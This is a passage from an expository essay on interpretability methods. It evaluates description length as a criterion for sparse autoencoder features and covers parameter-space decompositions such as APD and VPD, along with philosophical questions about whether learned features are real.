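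The most direct way to send a code is to name each active latent and give its strength. Naming one of $N$ latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If a strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per vector is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 N)$$

At 7 bits per strength, a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activation values directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The SAE's message is therefore about a quarter as long, although the SAE captures only 93 percent of the variance.

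The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible activation vector. A token's vector depends on the text before it, so for sequences of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the dictionary needs $N = 50{,}257^{128}$ latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a description length of 13,993 bits per token. This seems to be an error, because 13,993 is 7 times $\log_2 N$, whereas their formula adds 7 to $\log_2 N$, which gives about 2,006. At 2,006 bits, the SAE still has the shorter description, but by a much smaller margin.

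A lookup table for a fixed sample would encode each token in far fewer bits. With one latent for each of 300 million tokens, naming the right latent takes only 28 bits. The table is a bad explanation because it also has to store 300 million directions, at 5,376 bits each. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's bits when the sample is large. This is reasonable for 25,000 latents, whose directions add less than half a bit per token. But if the dictionary can grow with the sample, only counting its bits rules out memorisation.

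The choice of tolerance also affects the result. Two of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, with 12,288 and 98,304 latents, have the same L0 of 43.9. The larger one needs 3 more bits to name each latent, or about 132 more bits per token, but lowers the squared error from 1.46 to 1.14. Description length favours the smaller dictionary if its error is within the tolerance and the larger one if it isn't. A sender could avoid setting a tolerance by transmitting the error as well. By a rough calculation that treats the error as normally distributed and equally large in all 768 dimensions, the larger dictionary then saves

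$$\frac{768}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1.46}{1.14} \approx 137 \text{ bits}$$

per token, which almost exactly cancels its extra cost. An eightfold difference in size would make hardly any difference to the total.

### Latents that make sense separately

A short description can be as unreadable as a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity: someone who understands each latent separately also understands any combination of them. Without it, a reader of a 25,000-latent dictionary might have to study 312 million pairs. Ordinary SAE decoders add up separate directions, so they are compatible with the requirement. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of each value could then depend on all the others.

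The requirement also determines how to count bits, because the cost of a code becomes the sum of the costs of its latents. If a latent is either on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of inputs, its average cost under the best code is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A latent that is on half the time takes 1 bit per input to encode, and one that is on 1 percent of the time takes 0.08 bits.

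Ayonrinde and colleagues use this measure to ask when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10 percent of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each, and another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second dictionary always has a lower L0, so it always scores better on a sparsity objective. But if A and B are independent, the two latents take 0.938 bits per input and the three take 0.954, so splitting makes the description slightly longer. If A and B occur together on 8 percent of inputs, the three latents take only 0.685 bits, so splitting makes the description shorter.

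The result is less encouraging for hierarchies. Suppose 10 percent of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. There are three ways to code this:

| Latents | How the sender codes them | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | Separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | Separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" only when "animal" is on | 0.15 | 0.569 |

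Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the first and third rows and show that the third always gives a shorter description. They suggest SAEs with a tree structure, in which a child latent can be active only if its parent is. An ordinary SAE has no such structure, so the fair comparison is between the first two rows, where the general "animal" latent makes the description longer. For an ordinary SAE, description length therefore rewards feature absorption, as the L1 penalty does. Even with the tree, the saving in this example is less than 1 percent.

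### Six latents or nine

The colours and shapes show how much depends on the code. Suppose the three colours and three shapes are independent and equally likely, and every feature is either fully present or absent. These are the costs per input in bits:

| Code | Six latents, two active | Nine latents, one active |
|---|---|---|
| Name each active latent | 5.17 | 3.17 |
| Send a separate yes or no for every latent | 5.51 | 4.53 |
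| Use the fact that some latents exclude each other | 3.17 | 3.17 |

In the second row, each of the six latents is on for a third of inputs and takes 0.918 bits to encode, while each of the nine is on for a ninth and takes 0.503. The third code uses the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. It needs $\log_2 3$ bits for each choice, or $\log_2 9$ in total, which is the same number needed to choose one of the nine combinations.

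Describing the dictionary also takes bits. With 768 dimensions and 8 bits per number, the three extra directions add 18,432 bits. Under the yes-or-no code, the nine latents save 0.98 bits per input, so they offset this after about 18,800 inputs. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 80 extra directions and the saving is 1.30 bits per input, so offsetting them takes about 378,000 inputs. Both numbers are far smaller than the hundreds of millions of tokens in a typical SAE training run. If the sender uses the third code, the combinations save nothing and never offset the bits they add.

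A supporter of the method can reply that description length should always mean the shortest available description. Then the first two rows are irrelevant. The third gives a tie, and the smaller dictionary is preferred because it takes fewer bits to send, which matches intuition. But a sender who uses the third code has to know which latents exclude each other. For a real dictionary, researchers would have to discover such relationships among tens of thousands of latents and count the bits needed to state them. No general procedure can find the shortest possible description of arbitrary data, so in practice researchers always compare particular codes.

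The tie also depends on the features being all or nothing. If their strengths varied independently, accuracy alone would rule out the nine combinations, with no need to count bits.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels, aiming for the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the activations to about 5 bits per nonzero value, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and computed the entropy of the rounded values.

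In narrow dictionaries with many active latents, the description length grew in proportion to L0, because most of the bits encoded activation strengths. The latents looked like small fragments of digits. In very wide dictionaries with few active latents, most of the bits specified which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

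Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and plain sparsity would have favoured the near-copies of whole digits. But the experiment is small, and the judgement that strokes are the right units rests on how they look. The SAEs also compressed images, not the activity of a network. The result suggests that minimising description length can find reusable parts in data, but it does not test whether a network uses those parts.

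### Two explanations for one vector

The incoherence argument holds that the standard criteria, reconstruction error and L0, do not always determine a best explanation even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose a dictionary contains three directions with $\mathbf{d}_3 = \mathbf{d}_2 - \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_1$, where $\alpha$ is greater than −1. Then

$$\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = (1+\alpha)\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_3$$

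Both sides encode the same activation vector exactly, and each uses two latents. If the second and third latents have different written descriptions, the vector has two explanations, and neither criterion distinguishes between them.

Three latents in a 16,384-latent Gemma Scope dictionary roughly fit this pattern, with an $\alpha$ of 0.01. The descriptions for one code concern only symbols, while those for the other include expressions of inability. But with $\alpha$ this small, the second and third directions are almost identical, so the example may reflect a near-duplicate latent or a poor description more than a flaw in the criteria.

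A trained encoder always returns a single code, so it gives only one explanation. That explanation is still arbitrary, because another encoder trained for the same decoder could return the other code.

A stronger reply is that a good dictionary should not contain such triples, because they violate the lower bound of the isometry property that Peng and colleagues assume. That bound makes exact sparse codes unique.

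This guarantee weakens quickly when reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose the property ensures that the difference between two codes, once decoded, is at least $\gamma$ times as long as it was before. If both codes reconstruct the same vector with an error of at most $e$, they can still differ by up to $2e/\gamma$. An SAE that explains 85 percent of the variance typically leaves an error about 0.39 times as long as the vector (measured from the average activation). With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two codes could differ by up to 1.55 times the vector's length, so the condition hardly restricts them.

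Researchers could instead break ties with the L1 penalty, but it can be lower for a mixture, as it is with the "blue square" latent. If $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are perpendicular, $\alpha$ is −0.5, and all directions are scaled to length 1, the penalty is 2 for the separate latents and about 1.62 for the code that uses the mixture.

Description length can also break ties, since common activation values take fewer bits to encode than unusual ones. If the first latent usually has a strength near 1, a code that gives it a strength of 4 takes more bits. However, which values are usual depends on the codes the encoder tends to choose, so a researcher has to compare complete encoding rules, not single codes. Exact ties are still possible, for example between rotated sets of latents that cover the same circle.

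### Describing the weights instead

All these methods describe activations, which depend on both the network and the text that passes through it. A short description may therefore capture regularities in the text. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks and found latents that were easy to describe, although the networks had learned nothing. A network may still use a regularity in the text, but a compressed list of activations does not show whether or how it does.

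Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the same principle to a network's weights, the fixed numbers that it learned in training. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$ and splits it into components $P_c$, each as long as the original:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

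The components must sum to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Braun and colleagues call components that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms.

APD first runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then keeps only the components with the largest contributions, runs the network with their sum in place of the full weights, and trains them to reproduce the original output. To make the components simple, it penalises a smooth substitute for the total rank of the active components' matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a low-rank component does relatively little.

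Adding components in APD works differently from adding latents to a dictionary. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix that acts on $d$ dimensions at once. A transcoder, a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, can keep adding latents for increasingly narrow kinds of input. According to Braun and colleagues, APD would do best with one $d$-dimensional component, because if it added more, the components would no longer sum to the layer's weights.

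Braun and colleagues also propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then not be a feature unless the network had machinery specifically for that combination. The definition doesn't require people to understand the property, and it allows features with several dimensions. But it replaces the problem of identifying features with that of identifying mechanisms, and what counts as one mechanism depends on the measure of simplicity. They acknowledge that rank depends on how the network is divided into layers, so the same computation can look more complex if it is spread over two layers than if it happens in one.

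APD recovered the known mechanisms in three kinds of toy network, with small errors. One was the model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where it found a separate component for each input feature. But the method required a lot of compute and extensive tuning.

### Mechanisms in a small language model

Stochastic parameter decomposition, a 2025 successor, reduced the computation the approach required in two ways. It built components from rank-one matrices, which have the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$ and respond to one input direction by writing one output direction. It also replaced gradient estimates with a second network that predicts which components are needed for each input. To test the predictions, it weakened the supposedly unnecessary components by random amounts and checked whether the output changed.

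*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, also searches for the most damaging way to weaken the unnecessary pieces. The paper calls the rank-one pieces subcomponents. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

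Without tests of many combinations, the shortest description could be another lookup table. It could have a separate component for every training input, chosen to produce the right output and marked as the only one necessary for that input. Each input would then need a single component, but we would learn nothing from the components about how the network works. The table fails once the output must stay correct when other components are partly switched on.

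VPD does not fully meet its own standard. When the model runs with only the subcomponents that VPD marks as necessary, its prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. After a 20-step search for damaging combinations, the output differs moderately from the original, and after 160 steps it is completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to survive every such search, because the search can exploit tiny interference effects that hardly matter on ordinary inputs.

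The best evidence for VPD is that its subcomponents seem to split less than transcoder latents when more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range, and the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of active latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. They also found that, at a cosine threshold of 0.5, 57 percent of units in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one for one type of transcoder, compared with 2.7 percent for VPD. This comparison is weaker evidence because VPD units often have no close match at all.

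Retraining from different seeds exposed this lack of matches. The table gives the average cosine between each unit and its nearest neighbour in another run:

| Method | Average cosine between seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoders for single layers, trained to reproduce activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoders across layers, trained to reproduce activations | 0.61 |
| Transcoders for single layers, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
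| Transcoders across layers, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, complete rank-one matrices | 0.28 |

The last figure looks especially low partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their input and output directions. It is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. Much of VPD's disadvantage may also come from training on the output, because transcoders with that objective agree no better. Even so, the number of subcomponents in use is much more stable than their identity.

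Bushnaq and colleagues respond by questioning whether there is a single correct decomposition. They suggest that many decompositions could be equally good, just as networks may be easy to train because many settings of their weights work equally well. They consider agreement between seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness to the network's computation.

Choosing the boundaries of a mechanism involves a further choice of code. To group subcomponents from different layers into larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

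$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\,r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is needed, and $r_i$ is its total rank. The first term is the cost of naming the group and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The researcher sets the balance between them with $\alpha$. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two equally common subcomponents are each needed on half of the occasions when the other is. They belong together if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6 and apart if it is higher.

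Bushnaq and colleagues say that they are minimising a proxy for what they want. Sparse dictionaries are trained to give short descriptions of activations, and VPD is trained to give short descriptions of the weights that an input requires. An explanation of the network would need a short description of the computation itself, including the nonlinear steps, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is. A neuron-by-neuron description is exact, but Braun and colleagues reject it as too long and too polysemantic. Recent evidence that neurons are often interpretable weakens the objection about polysemanticity more than the one about length.

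### Whether the features are real

Even a perfect measure of simplicity would not settle what it means for a feature to be real. The most ambitious answer is the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's activations consist of a definite set of features, each with its own direction and meaning. If so, a complete list of features and their connections would explain everything the network does. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that finding some meaningful directions does not show that everything in a network takes this form, because a network may have a stable tendency that no single part of it represents.

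The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example of such a tendency, a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early although no line of its code states that aim. A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that the tendency results from many small steps, each of which might use ordinary features. The claim about activations could then still hold, but researchers could not identify the tendency from a list of features unless they also understood how the steps combine.

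Peng and colleagues defend a version of the strong view as a falsifiable scientific theory. They say that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and that its strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt its assumptions. They base their case on the theory's predictions, such as the persistence of common latents in larger dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also give an intuitive reason to expect shared units. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, that person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. They compare this with human languages, nearly all of which have words for things like "river", "knee" and "five".

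The analogy is suggestive, but people everywhere have similar bodies and surroundings, which could also explain the shared words. The argument also works only if trees and sidewalks sometimes occur separately. If every tree stood beside a sidewalk, "sidewalktree" would be the most efficient word, and no observation would show that it combined two things.

Paulo and Belrose take a pragmatic view, treating a dictionary only as a useful way to divide up activation space. This allows researchers to judge latents by whether they help to predict or change behaviour. However, a dictionary that is useful for known tasks may still miss a dangerous mechanism nobody has thought of. A pragmatist can answer that no method has yet produced a complete list, so researchers have to work with partial descriptions and test them, whatever they believe about real features.

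Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" offers a position between these two. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it permits a shorter description than listing the data bit by bit. Whether a description is shorter does not depend on anyone's opinion, so patterns are not merely subjective. But the same data can contain several patterns, and two observers may reasonably prefer different ones if one accepts more errors in return for a simpler description.

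By this standard, the six features and the nine combinations are both real patterns, since each replaces 6,144 bits of raw activation values with a few bits per input. A latent that appears in only one training run can also be real. It may fail to reappear only because other patterns describe the same activations about equally well.

One objection to this test is that it counts too many features as real, because latents from a random network can also shorten the description of its activations. Those latents do describe real patterns, but the patterns may be in the text. To support a claim about what the network has learned, researchers can apply the same test to different data, asking whether a latent shortens the description of the weights or of how the output changes under interventions.

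A harder objection to answer is that description length depends on the code. For general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem limits this dependence. Changing the language alters the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is, because the description can include a translator. A large enough difference in compression therefore remains whichever language is used. The theorem does not cover restricted codes, such as a separate yes or no for each latent, whose lengths can differ on every input. It also does not settle the choice between six latents and nine, because their shortest codes are equally long on each input and the remaining difference of 18,432 bits could be smaller than a translator.

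Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in 2025 that simplicity is only one virtue of a good explanation. They drew on several traditions in the philosophy of science, including Thomas Kuhn's list of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and David Deutsch's view that good explanations are hard to vary. They also called for a clearer definition of simplicity. However, if the virtues aren't weighted, researchers could use them to justify whichever explanation they already prefer.

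However, the virtues sometimes coincide. A lookup table is accurate on its own sample, but it has no scope beyond it, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Deutsch's criterion also accounts for how easy an explanation is to vary, which bit counts leave out. If training with another seed can replace a latent with a different one without making the explanation less accurate or longer, the explanation is easy to vary at that point, however short it is.
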